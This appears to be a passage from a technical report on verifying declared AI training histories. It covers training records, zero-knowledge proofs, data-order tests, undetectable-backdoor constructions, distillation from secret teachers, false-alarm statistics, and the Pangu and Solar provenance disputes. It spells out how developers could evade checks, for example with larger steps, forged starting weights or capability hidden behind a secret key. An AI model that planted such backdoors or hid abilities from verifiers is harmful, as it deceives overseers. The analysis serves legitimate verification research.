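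The verifier could look for this by adding up the differences Ŵ − W from several reruns. Rounding errors from honest training should point in mostly unrelated directions, so their total over 25 reruns would be about five times the size of a single error. Repeated pushes in the same direction would add up to 25 times the size of a single push. I don't know of any test of this method on a fine-tune meant to disguise a model's training history.

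Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance in their experiments. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs, regularly rounds the results, and records the direction of rounding whenever a value is close to the point where it could go either way. An auditor using a different kind of chip then rounds those values in the same direction. This produced identical weights on all three kinds of chip for ResNet-50, an image model, and a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters.

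The verifier can then compare hashes instead of distances. If the auditor repeats the whole run and gets a different final hash, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the two runs differ. With 240 checkpoints, that takes about eight comparisons. Repeating an entire 10^24-operation run would be very expensive, but a verifier could exactly replay chosen segments.

### Training Witnesses

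Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check individual training steps instead of long segments. Their aim is to let researchers trust each other's published results, and their system has four parts:

1. Before and after every step, a program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed thin matrix and hashes the results. This fingerprint is much cheaper than saving the weights.
2. The program also hashes the data and the optimizer's state, meaning the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, and adds everything to a signed chain.
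3. A random draw, which the trainer can't predict, selects about 1% of the steps. The program immediately replays each selected step and compares the result.
4. The verifier checks the chain and confirms that the released model matches a fingerprint in it.

The last check compares the declared model's fingerprint with the record. If the developer fine-tunes the model after the record ends, the two no longer match.

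If the developer instead hides the fine-tune among the recorded steps, detection depends on the number of steps. With 1% of steps replayed, the chance of replaying at least one of k false steps is 1 − 0.99^k. For a billion-token fine-tune, this gives:

| Tokens per step | Steps | Chance of replaying at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | More than 99.99% |
| 4 million | 250 | 92% |
| 16 million | 63 | 47% |

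A developer could therefore improve its odds of avoiding detection by taking fewer, larger steps. The verifier could respond by requiring more replays of unusually large steps and of steps near the end of training.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When it replayed 1% of training steps, it detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time, at any amount large enough to matter for data poisoning. The detection rates closely matched those their theory predicted. In the same comparison, the memorization test from Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect added data. Liu and Sharma also tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's outputs while keeping its fingerprint the same, and the system detected every version they report.

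In the 2-billion-parameter run, the system increased memory use by up to 11% and training time by up to 19%, which is a lot for a company training at the frontier.

The system's assumptions would also be less likely to hold under a treaty. The program runs on the trainer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or modify it without breaking the record. A government with skilled hackers might be able to do so.

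### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or weights. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first such proof for deep learning training, and handled models with tens of millions of parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tunes that train only a small set of added weights. Its proof allows for small rounding differences but fails if the developer swaps in forbidden data, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings. An honest developer could use it to show that a declared fine-tune did only what the declaration describes.

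Some proofs about training would not expose an undeclared fine-tune. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a kind that certifies only that a checkpoint reaches a claimed objective value on inputs an auditor chooses. If that value is the loss, a disguised model would pass, because its loss is what the developer claims.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a system for verifying the largest pretraining runs. The developer commits to the model design, starting weights and data before training, and publishes hashes of intermediate calculations during it. A device controlled by the auditor hashes the messages between machines. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer reruns them and proves that they match both sets of hashes. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the paper estimates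 that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months.

The auditor's device can detect extra training steps by counting messages. If the developer trained on ten times the committed data, nine out of ten steps would use data outside the commitment, and checking two steps at random would catch this 99% of the time. Counting messages and checking steps both work only if the secret training happened on the monitored machines.

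Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems with their proposal. They say nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use, and they would have to redesign the protocol if this proved impossible. The proposal doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each token) or training across several data centres. They also expect hundreds of random hardware errors in a run of this size, and a developer could pass off deliberate changes as such errors.

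An auditor who checks only a sample of training steps is likely to miss a short deviation. If the declared run had 600,000 steps of 4 million tokens and the auditor checked 1,000 at random, the chance of checking at least one of the 250 steps in a disguising fine-tune would be 34%. Proving a full step of the 405-billion-parameter model would cost about $14,000, so proving 1,000 steps would cost about $14 million.

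### Testing the declared order on the finished model

A verifier can check part of the record without rerunning any of the training by using a test from Kuditipudi and colleagues. The test relies on the fact that models best retain the text they were trained on most recently. The verifier samples passages from the declared data and computes the rank correlation between the probability the model gives each passage and the passage's position in the declared order. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the verifier can first subtract an unrelated model's scores for the same passages to reduce noise.

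If the developer shuffled the data randomly and the model was never trained on it in that order, the expected correlation is zero. The real correlations were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them measurable. With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero and would occur by chance about once in 10^23 tries.

The test has already exposed a wrong declaration, though the error was probably innocent. The documentation for the public model pythia-2.8b-deduped describes its training data as a version of a dataset with the duplicates removed. The test indicated, with a p-value of 10^-60, that the model was trained on the version with duplicates.

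If the verifier found a correlation between the disguised model and the order from another run, that would suggest an undeclared history. Finding no correlation with the declared order would suggest that the developer invented that order, but this evidence is weaker. A disguise that raises the loss sharply might weaken the trace even if the declared order is true. The three fine-tunes that came closest to escaping the test had losses of 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for their base models.

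A developer could also declare the last 2.4 trillion tokens of the secret run, in their true order, as the entire training run, and the correlation would then be real.

### Training before the record begins

That false declaration would pass most of the other tests too. If the developer starts the record from weights it has already trained on 21.6 trillion tokens, the verifier can still reproduce every later segment. Liu and Sharma assume the verifier already has the true starting weights, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave the origin of those weights to future work.

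The verifier could first measure the model's loss at the start of the record. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens assigns them nearly equal probability, so its loss is about 11.8. The loss of a model trained on trillions of tokens would be far lower. But a developer could scramble the last layer to raise the loss while keeping what the other layers had learned. The verifier could also check whether the weights look statistically random, but Choi and colleagues consider such checks too loose to stop a determined cheat.

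Their solution is to make the developer generate the starting weights from a seed that it can't freely choose:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, r)

H is a hash function, d₁, d₂ and so on are the items in the dataset, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer can vary to run several experiments. A public random number generator turns s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The verifier repeats the calculation and checks that the weights match.

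Trained weights can't pass this check. If s has 256 bits, it can produce at most 2^256 sets of starting weights. Seventy billion 16-bit numbers have about 2^(10^12) possible settings, so the chance of the generator producing a trained model is effectively zero. The rule also makes it hard to design data that steers the model toward chosen weights, since changing one item changes both the starting weights and the order of all the other items. The rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because nobody can hash the model's own answers in advance.

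Many honest runs start from an existing model. Jia and colleagues allow this if the earlier model has a valid training record, so that the records trace back to a random initialization. Models that predate the agreement may have no record. For those without one, the verifier would have to accept other evidence or assume a high figure for the compute used to train them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building this chain with secure processors attached to the chips. Each processor would issue a signed receipt for the computation behind every intermediate result, and together the receipts would cover training from the random starting weights to the final ones.

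Even a complete chain can miss compute that enters through the training data. If the developer distilled the secret model into a new one with a properly random start, every segment would reproduce, and the order test would match the declared order. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the general problem of compute smuggled in through data and think it is probably solvable. One option would be to require receipts for machine-written data too, but the verifier would still need a way to recognize such data when the developer passes it off as human writing.

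## Which disguises can weight inspection not reveal?

If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, a dishonest trainer can alter some kinds of model in a way that no practical test will detect, even if the verifier has all the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their proof does not cover ordinary language models, and the hidden change is quite unlike a disguise. A more realistic problem is a developer who distils a secret model into a fresh one.

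### A change that no practical test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, so that a small secret change to any application reverses the decision. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test flags honestly trained and backdoored models at practically the same rate. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

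Their main example is a simple kind of model called random Fourier features. For an input x, it computes

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The vectors gᵢ and offsets bᵢ are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. To plant the backdoor, the company picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 2.5 or −1.5. Adding k to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign, so a feature of 0.81 becomes −0.81. The sum of the features also changes sign, which turns a refusal into an approval.

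The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could distinguish the company's vectors from ordinary random ones only by solving a problem as hard as the lattice problems that underlie post-quantum cryptography. Nobody has proved that those problems are hard, but cryptographers have studied them closely. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation of the backdoor in ordinary scientific software, and reports that statistical tests found no difference between tampered and clean models.

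The 2022 paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random units, under a different hardness assumption. In both cases the hidden layer stays random, whereas developers of language models train every layer. Another construction works for any model but protects only against a tester who sends queries. It adds a component that checks each input for a secret digital signature, and an inspector who reads the weights could find that component.

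### Later work on larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to neural networks in general. The trainer scrambles the finished model with indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. Honest developers must scramble their models in the same way, or the tampered one would stand out. The version for language models also assumes a suitable method of hiding messages in text. The work is purely theoretical, and the parties to an agreement could refuse to accept scrambled models.

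In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) consider such obfuscation far from practical. Their own backdoor works in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, a layer ordinary language models don't have. In those networks, the honest and tampered weights have almost the same distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which is which.

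Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, studied models closer to those in real use. They planted backdoors in trained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers, and hid them with random noise in the weights. Three existing detectors did little better than chance, with an average advantage equivalent to 56% accuracy. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise, not with the original weights.

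Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training would not produce that noisy reference. They conjecture that their backdoor for image models is undetectable, but only to a tester without a clean model for comparison. They note that an earlier language-model backdoor, by Draguns and colleagues, is not fully undetectable from the weights. So none of this work proves the result for a language model trained in the usual way.

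### Why a disguise is different

These backdoors are hard to find partly because they are triggered only by inputs that are extremely rare in ordinary data, so the tampered model performs like an untampered one on nearly everything a tester might try. A disguise has to do more, because it must change a compute signal.

If a fine-tune raises a model's loss from 1.9 to 2.0, measuring the loss is an efficient test that would distinguish the original and fine-tuned checkpoints nearly every time. A successful disguise therefore can't be undetectable, in the theorem's sense, to a verifier who has both checkpoints.

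If the verifier has only the declared model, the disguised model must resemble an honest model trained with 10^24 operations, and a loss of 2.0 may be normal for such a model. Proving this disguise undetectable would require showing that no efficient test can separate disguised models from honest ones. With random Fourier features, the honest random vectors follow a known normal distribution, so the trainer has an exact target to imitate. The trainer of a language model has no such exact target, because nobody can write down the distribution of honestly trained weights. The theorem does not show that a perfect disguise exists, but no known result rules one out.

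The theorem is more relevant if the developer hides the model's ability instead of damaging it. In principle, a model could predict text as well as one trained with 10^25 FLOP when the prompt contains a secret key, and only as well as one trained with 10^24 FLOP otherwise. The signature construction suggests that queries alone might never reveal the hidden ability. But it would still be in the weights, where other compute signals or a relearning test might expose it.

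Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can rebuild a network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. That would block a relearning test, but a model that did not respond to training at all would be an obvious sign of tampering.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a developer installs the key by fine-tuning on labelled examples, a verifier with as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, rules that were too hard to reconstruct were also too hard to install. However, the verifier would need examples that contain the key, and the result doesn't cover discovering that a rule exists.

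### One set of weights, several histories

Different training histories can also produce the same weights. Each training step depends on the average of the adjustments computed for the examples in a batch, so two examples with adjustments of 1 and 3 produce the same step as two with adjustments of 2. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) used this to replace examples in a training log while keeping the resulting checkpoints nearly the same. They conclude that an auditor cannot establish from the weights that a model never learned from particular data, and has to examine the training procedure. Similarly, the weights cannot establish how much training a model had if an honest run of 10^24 operations could have ended at the disguised weights.

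Forging a log this way is hard in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found existing forgeries easy to detect, because the replacement batches do not reproduce the original steps closely enough. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the size of the set of data that could forge a step to within an error ε by

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r counts the directions in which changing the data hardly affects the step. If ε is 0.01 and d − r is 100, the bound is 10^-100. A forger searches deliberately instead of drawing data at random, so this doesn't make forgery impossible. It does mean that a verifier is very unlikely to meet a false match by accident.

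### Copies with no inherited weights

A developer can avoid both the disguising fine-tune and the forged log by distilling a secret 10^25-operation model into a new one and declaring only the new one. The declaration that the new model started from a random initialization and was trained with 10^24 operations is then true but incomplete.

Ancestry tests find no link between a distilled student and its teacher. Reordering the teacher's hidden units doesn't change its outputs, so it doesn't change the student's training data either. The student therefore can't contain any information about the order of those units, which is what row matching looks for. *modelDNA* describes distillation as "invisible to weight forensics by construction". Thakur and Khoury found that distilled students scored no higher than independent models, and they treat even a perfect imitator as unrelated.

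A possible exception is a student trained to copy the teacher's internal layers as well as its outputs. The gate and up test of Zhu and colleagues detected a rebuilt block that had been trained to imitate the original, so it might also detect such a student.

A verifier can still use a training record to confirm the 10^24 operations used to train the student, but not the teacher's compute. The best evidence of the teacher's compute is outside the weights, in logs from the chips that trained the teacher and generated the student's training text. The verifier can also ask where that text came from.

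**Traces in behaviour.** A student model may reproduce patterns in its teacher's writing. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested this with a watermark, a statistical preference for certain words that a detector can recognize. Two watermarked teachers each wrote 40,000 texts of 512 tokens, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them. The detector flagged 79% and 81% of the students' texts, compared with about 1% for students of unmarked teachers. The difference would be clear from 100 of a student's texts. An agreement could require watermarks in large declared models, but a developer using a secret teacher would leave the watermark out.

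Unplanned habits are a much weaker sign. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small models to favour a particular animal, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained student models on the numbers. They then measured how much more likely each student was than a control student to name that animal.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
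|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that such transfer requires a shared initialization. Tang and colleagues show that it doesn't, but a verifier would not have a matched control, and without one a rise of a point or two would be very hard to interpret.

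Some methods test for distillation directly, but they need a suspected teacher. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) assumes query access to both the teacher and the student. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) uses the student's weights and can pick the most likely teacher from a list, but its experiments covered image models, and a secret teacher would not be on the list.

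### Published, secret and randomly drawn tests

Publishing a test lets developers train against it, but keeping it secret gives an accused developer good reason to reject the finding. *modelDNA*, for example, uses a public formula to choose which weights to sample, so a developer can work out which ones it will check.

Because the positions are public, anyone can repeat the comparison, which matters when a model's origin is disputed. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the connection, the group's analysis went offline, and according to *modelDNA* no neutral party could repeat it. But a developer can also use the public positions to choose which weights to alter.

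Keeping the positions secret would prevent that, but the accused developer could not check the result. The verifier could publish a hash of the positions beforehand and reveal the positions when it makes an accusation. This would prove that the verifier had not chosen them to fit the result, but it would then need new positions for the next inspection.

A random draw avoids most of this trade-off. The verifier publishes the method, the developer hands over the weights, and the two sides then draw the positions. To keep either side from steering the draw, each can choose a long random number, publish its hash, and reveal the number once both hashes are public. The two numbers together determine the positions, and anyone can repeat the test afterwards.

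*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game that shows why randomness helps the defender even when the attacker knows the detection method. The attacker chooses a function. An input is then drawn at random, and the attacker alters the function to give the wrong answer on that input and almost no others. The defender sees a function and an input, and must decide whether the function was altered.

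If the attacker could choose the input, the original and altered functions would be interchangeable, so no defence could work. With a random input, a defender can succeed for functions that are easy to learn, but for general circuits no efficient defence exists under cryptographic assumptions. An inspection is more favourable to the verifier because the random input is drawn after the developer has finished altering the model.

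Drawing whole tests at random also works, as long as the developer can't prepare for all of them. Suppose there are 20 public tests, the developer has trained against 15, and any of the other five would expose the disguise. If the verifier draws four, the developer escapes detection 28% of the time. If the developer has trained against 19, it escapes 80% of the time.

### Sorting the disguises

No published experiment has tried these checks on an actual disguise, so the sorting below is a judgement from neighbouring evidence.

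| Disguise | Most promising check | Prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tune, when the verifier has a late earlier checkpoint and the true recipe | Measure both checkpoints and rerun the declared fine-tune | Cheap tests would probably catch it |
| Higher loss only on known test passages | Fresh passages drawn after the handover | Cheap tests would probably catch it |
| Descendant of an available model, declared as new | Gate and up test | Cheap tests would probably catch it |
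| Trained weights declared as a random start | Seed that the developer can't freely choose | Needs records |
| Descendant of a secret model | Chip snapshots or access to the parent | Needs facility inspection |
| Distillation from a secret model on monitored chips | Chip logs and the origin of the training text | Needs records and facility inspection |
| Distillation from a teacher trained at an unknown site, with its text passed off as human writing | None established | No known answer |
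| Fine-tune that makes every compute signal agree and resists relearning, when the verifier has only the final weights | None established | No known answer |
| Full ability hidden behind a secret key, in a form that resists relearning | None established | No known answer |

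## How often would an honest developer be accused?

Suppose an agreement covers 200 declared models, two of which have been fine-tuned to disguise their training history. The verifier's test catches 95% of disguised models and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On average, it flags 1.9 of the two disguised models and 2.0 of the 198 honest ones, so about half of the flagged models are honest.

Writing this as odds makes it easier to see what would help. Before the test, the odds that a particular model is disguised are 2 to 198, or 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

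likelihood ratio = (flagged share of disguised models) / (flagged share of honest models) = 0.95 / 0.01 = 95

Suppose 1% of models have been fine-tuned to disguise their training history, and a test catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of honest models. A flag would then be right 49% of the time. Catching every disguise would raise that only to about 50%, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to 91%. For a flag to be right 99% of the time, the test could wrongly flag only about one honest model in 10,000.

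Nobody has measured detection or false-positive rates for disguises. The closest figures may be Bulut's, where GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones. At those rates, if 2 of 200 declared models were disguised, there would be an average of 1.7 correct flags and 4.3 false ones, so about 28% of flags would be correct.

### A second test on the same weights

Giving every flagged model a second test would reduce false accusations. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and makes errors independently of it, both tests would flag an average of 1.8 disguised models and 0.02 honest ones. About 99% of the models flagged twice would then be disguised. However, the share of disguised models missed would rise from 5% to about 10%.

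But two tests on the same weights can easily make the same mistake. For example, an unusually thorough cooldown can make tests of loss and of quantization damage both overestimate an honest model's training compute. The value of the follow-up depends on how many of the wrongly flagged models it flags again:

| Wrongly flagged models that the follow-up also flags | False double flags | Correct double flags | Chance that a double flag is right |
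|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated mistakes) | 0.02 | 1.8 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 48% |

To find out which row applies, the verifier would need a collection of honest models that failed the original test. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would have to test about 2,000 honest models to find 20. Errors in evidence from outside the weights, such as a training record or a dated release, are more likely to be unrelated to the original test's errors, because an odd cooldown doesn't affect that evidence.

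False alarms can also cluster by developer, because the 1% is an average over all honest models. If one company gives all 20 of its models the same unusual cooldown, a test that mistakes that cooldown for a disguising fine-tune could flag all 20 and no other company's models.

### How many honest models does a threshold need?

So far the false alarm rate has been an assumption. In practice, the verifier has to estimate it from models it knows came from honest developers or, for a test of ancestry, from models it knows are unrelated.

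Thakur and Khoury call two models related if their score is higher than the reference model's score against every unrelated model in a comparison set. If the declared model is also unrelated and comes from the same population as the comparison models, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to score highest. The p-value therefore can't fall below

1/(n + 1)

With seven unrelated models for comparison, as in the Llama 2 test, the lowest false alarm rate that can be guaranteed is 1/8, or 12.5%. At that rate, about 25 of 198 honest models would be falsely accused. The true rate is probably much lower, because the related and unrelated models' scores were far apart, but seven models are too few to establish that.

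The count also has to exclude near-duplicates. Thakur and Khoury point out that a root model and its descendants count only once. Their GPT-2 benchmark has 24 comparisons between unrelated models, but those models come from only three roots.

A verifier can get a smaller p-value from seven scores by assuming a shape for their distribution, but the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the declared model scores six standard deviations above the average of the seven. If the scores follow a bell curve and the verifier treats the measured average and standard deviation as exact, the p-value is about one in a billion. If the verifier accounts for the error in estimating both from only seven models, it rises to about 0.0007. Without any assumption about the shape, it is 0.125.

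The verifier would need 99 unrelated models with the same depth and width to reach a p-value of 0.01 by ranking alone. A new frontier architecture may have none, in which case the formula gives a p-value of 1 and the test can't support an accusation. Training small models with the developer's code, as suggested earlier for compute signals, would help only if their scores carry over to full-size models.

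The shuffling tests of Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by using shuffled copies of the reference model in place of unrelated models. If the reference model had an ordinary training history, the false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.01 is provably 1%, even for an architecture nobody has used before. A test for disguise can't use this method because it needs honestly fine-tuned models for comparison, and shuffling can't produce them.

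### The OLMo control

For tests of ancestry, two models that the same developer trained from scratch on the same data are a hard case. They are honestly unrelated but have nearly everything else in common. Zhu and colleagues built such a pair by training two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters on the same dataset, changing only the initialization and the order of the data. They compared the two at four points in training and got these p-values:

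| Training tokens | Matching weights | Matching activations | Distance with 99 copies | Gate and up matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.07 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.06 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.93 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.64 | 0.027 |

At a threshold of 0.05, only one of the 16 values, 0.027, would be a false alarm. If all 16 were independent, at least one would be this low about 35% of the time. They aren't fully independent, since they all come from the same two training runs, but the estimate shows that one value this low among 16 is not surprising.

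Still, this value comes from the gate and up test, the only one of the four without a guarantee, and that test's scores fall from each checkpoint to the next. Four unrelated numbers would be in descending order one time in 24. Models trained on the same data may gradually come to look slightly related under this test. Zhu and colleagues see little difference between the checkpoints, and four values are too few to show whether there is a trend. But 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of the 2.4 trillion in the 70-billion-parameter example, so a slow drift would have much longer to build up there.

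The 141 unrelated pairs of public models offer some reassurance, because their gate and up scores were evenly spread after full-length training. But this evidence is limited because the 21 models descend from six base models, which make only 15 pairs of independent base models, and most of those six come from different developers with different data. Repeating the OLMo control at trillions of tokens would help.

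Meanwhile, with the one-in-a-billion threshold suggested earlier for this test, a score of 0.027 would be nowhere near an accusation.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

Two public disputes show what happens when an accuser uses a weaker statistic. Huawei released its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Within days, the anonymous group HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means copying parts of an ordinary model into the parallel "experts" of a larger one and continuing training.

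*LLM Fingerprint*, a summary of the analysis, explains the statistic behind the claimed correlation of 0.927. For each layer, HonestAGI computed the standard deviation of the entries in each of the four attention matrices, then normalized the results across layers. This gives a curve for each kind of matrix, showing how the spread of the weights changes with depth. HonestAGI then compared Pangu's curves with Qwen's.

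An advantage of using a matrix's standard deviation is that reordering the model's units doesn't change it. But it reduces millions of weights to a single number, so the comparison uses only a few dozen numbers for each kind of matrix. Smooth curves of that length can easily correlate strongly even when their shapes differ. For example, a curve that rises linearly with depth and one that rises with the square of depth have a correlation of 0.97. Two companies that use similar architectures and settings might therefore get similar curves without copying any weights.

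To convert a correlation of 0.927 into a false alarm rate, an investigator would need to test many independently trained models of similar design and measure how often their scores exceed 0.9.

Huawei's AI laboratory denied the claim on 5 July. According to The Decoder, it said Huawei had developed the model in-house and trained it from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Yicai Global reports that the laboratory said the team had referred to other open-source code, but a developer can use someone's code without inheriting their model's weights.

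Neither the correlation nor the denial establishes whether Pangu descends from Qwen, so the case can't count as either a success or a false alarm for the method. The gate and up test would have suited the claim better, because both companies had published their weights and the test can compare individual blocks of models with different architectures. If Huawei had copied Qwen's feed-forward blocks into Pangu's experts, thousands of hidden units should still match.

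### Solar Open and GLM

The dispute over Solar Open 100B is easier to judge, because the accuser later published a correction. The Korean startup Upstage had entered the model in a government competition for models trained from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, who heads the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

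Ko's evidence came from the models' normalization layers, which keep the size of the activations steady and then multiply each entry by a learned number. Each layer has 4,096 such numbers in both models. KoreaTechDesk reported a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' numbers, while Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives the original figure as 0.99.

Either figure sounds conclusive, but the numbers in a normalization layer start at 1 and mostly stay positive. Any two such lists point in roughly the same direction. Take two short ones:

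A = (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0)

B = (1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1)

Their cosine similarity is 0.995, although the rises and dips in A bear no relation to those in B. For long, unrelated lists, the expected value is about

cos ≈ 1 / √((1 + v_A²)(1 + v_B²))

where v is a list's standard deviation divided by its average. If both lists vary by 20% around their averages, the cosine similarity is already 0.96.

Pearson correlation removes this effect by subtracting each list's average before comparing the lists. The Pearson correlation between A and B is exactly zero. The centred residual uses the same logic, subtracting a component that unrelated models share.

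Sionic AI repeated the comparison with both measures and added two controls. INTELLECT-3 is a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE is unrelated to either disputed model. The table shows the layer where each pair had its highest cosine similarity.

| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
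| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |

With 4,096 numbers per layer, chance produces correlations of about 0.016 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.02 is not evidence that two models are related. Cosine similarity did not distinguish the disputed pair from an unrelated one, and comparison with a single unrelated model was enough to reveal the mistake.

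A check inside the two models would have revealed it too. If Upstage had started from GLM, layer 10 of Solar should resemble layer 10 of GLM more than it resembles GLM's layer 30. But the average cosine similarity was almost the same for layers in the same position (0.950) as for layers in different positions (0.940), and so were the average correlations (0.013 and 0.011). As in the shuffling test, the mismatched pairs show what score to expect when neither layer derives from the other.

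Sionic AI concluded that its original evidence did not show that one model was derived from another, but also that normalization layers alone are not enough to tell. These layers make up a tiny part of the model, and further training could have changed them.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, had already answered on 2 January by presenting training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, according to Digital Today. The loss curves started high and fell gradually, as they would for a model trained from scratch.

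Some of Upstage's other arguments were weaker. Kim said the disputed layers contain about 0.0004% of the model's parameters and that the other 99.9996% are completely different from other models. But the accusation compared only those layers, so it provided no evidence about the rest. Kim also noted that Solar shares only 41% of its vocabulary with the other model, compared with more than 70% for typical models of the same family. But a developer can replace an inherited model's vocabulary, so low overlap doesn't rule out descent.

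South Korea's science ministry had said it would judge originality by evidence such as random initialization and a complete training history, and it gave Upstage's submission an extra round of checks. Upstage advanced to the second stage on 15 January, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). But the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud over the weights of an encoder, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Naver had admitted using a vision encoder from Alibaba, which turns images into input for the language model, according to Lee's *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (2026).

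The Solar accusation was very probably a false alarm, but it still burdened Upstage. The company answered within a day, but it had to reveal internal records in public, two weeks before the government's decision and, as KoreaTechDesk notes, while preparing to sell shares on the stock market. A company without orderly training records would have found it much harder to reply.

KoreaTechDesk also quotes Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, who said that cosine similarity alone can't establish plagiarism and called for methods based on variance and distributions. HonestAGI's statistic was based on variance, but it did not settle the Pangu dispute. Changing the statistic helps only if someone also measures what values it gives for unrelated models.

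### Routine screening

Companies that use other people's models have begun to screen them for undisclosed ancestry. The networking company Cisco offers a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, that combines five measurements of the weights, including one from the normalization layers, into a score between 0 and 1. It treats a score of 0.70 or more as a sign of shared origin. The score excludes vocabulary overlap because many independently trained models share a vocabulary.

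In a benchmark of 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, the tool misjudged four. All four involved extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers, so they appear to be missed relatives. But even a perfect record on the 56 unrelated pairs would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a test raises no false alarms on n independent honest cases, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is

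1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 56 cases the formula gives 5.2%, or about ten of the 198 honest models in the opening example. For the 24 known cases in the study of chip traces, it gives the 12% mentioned there.

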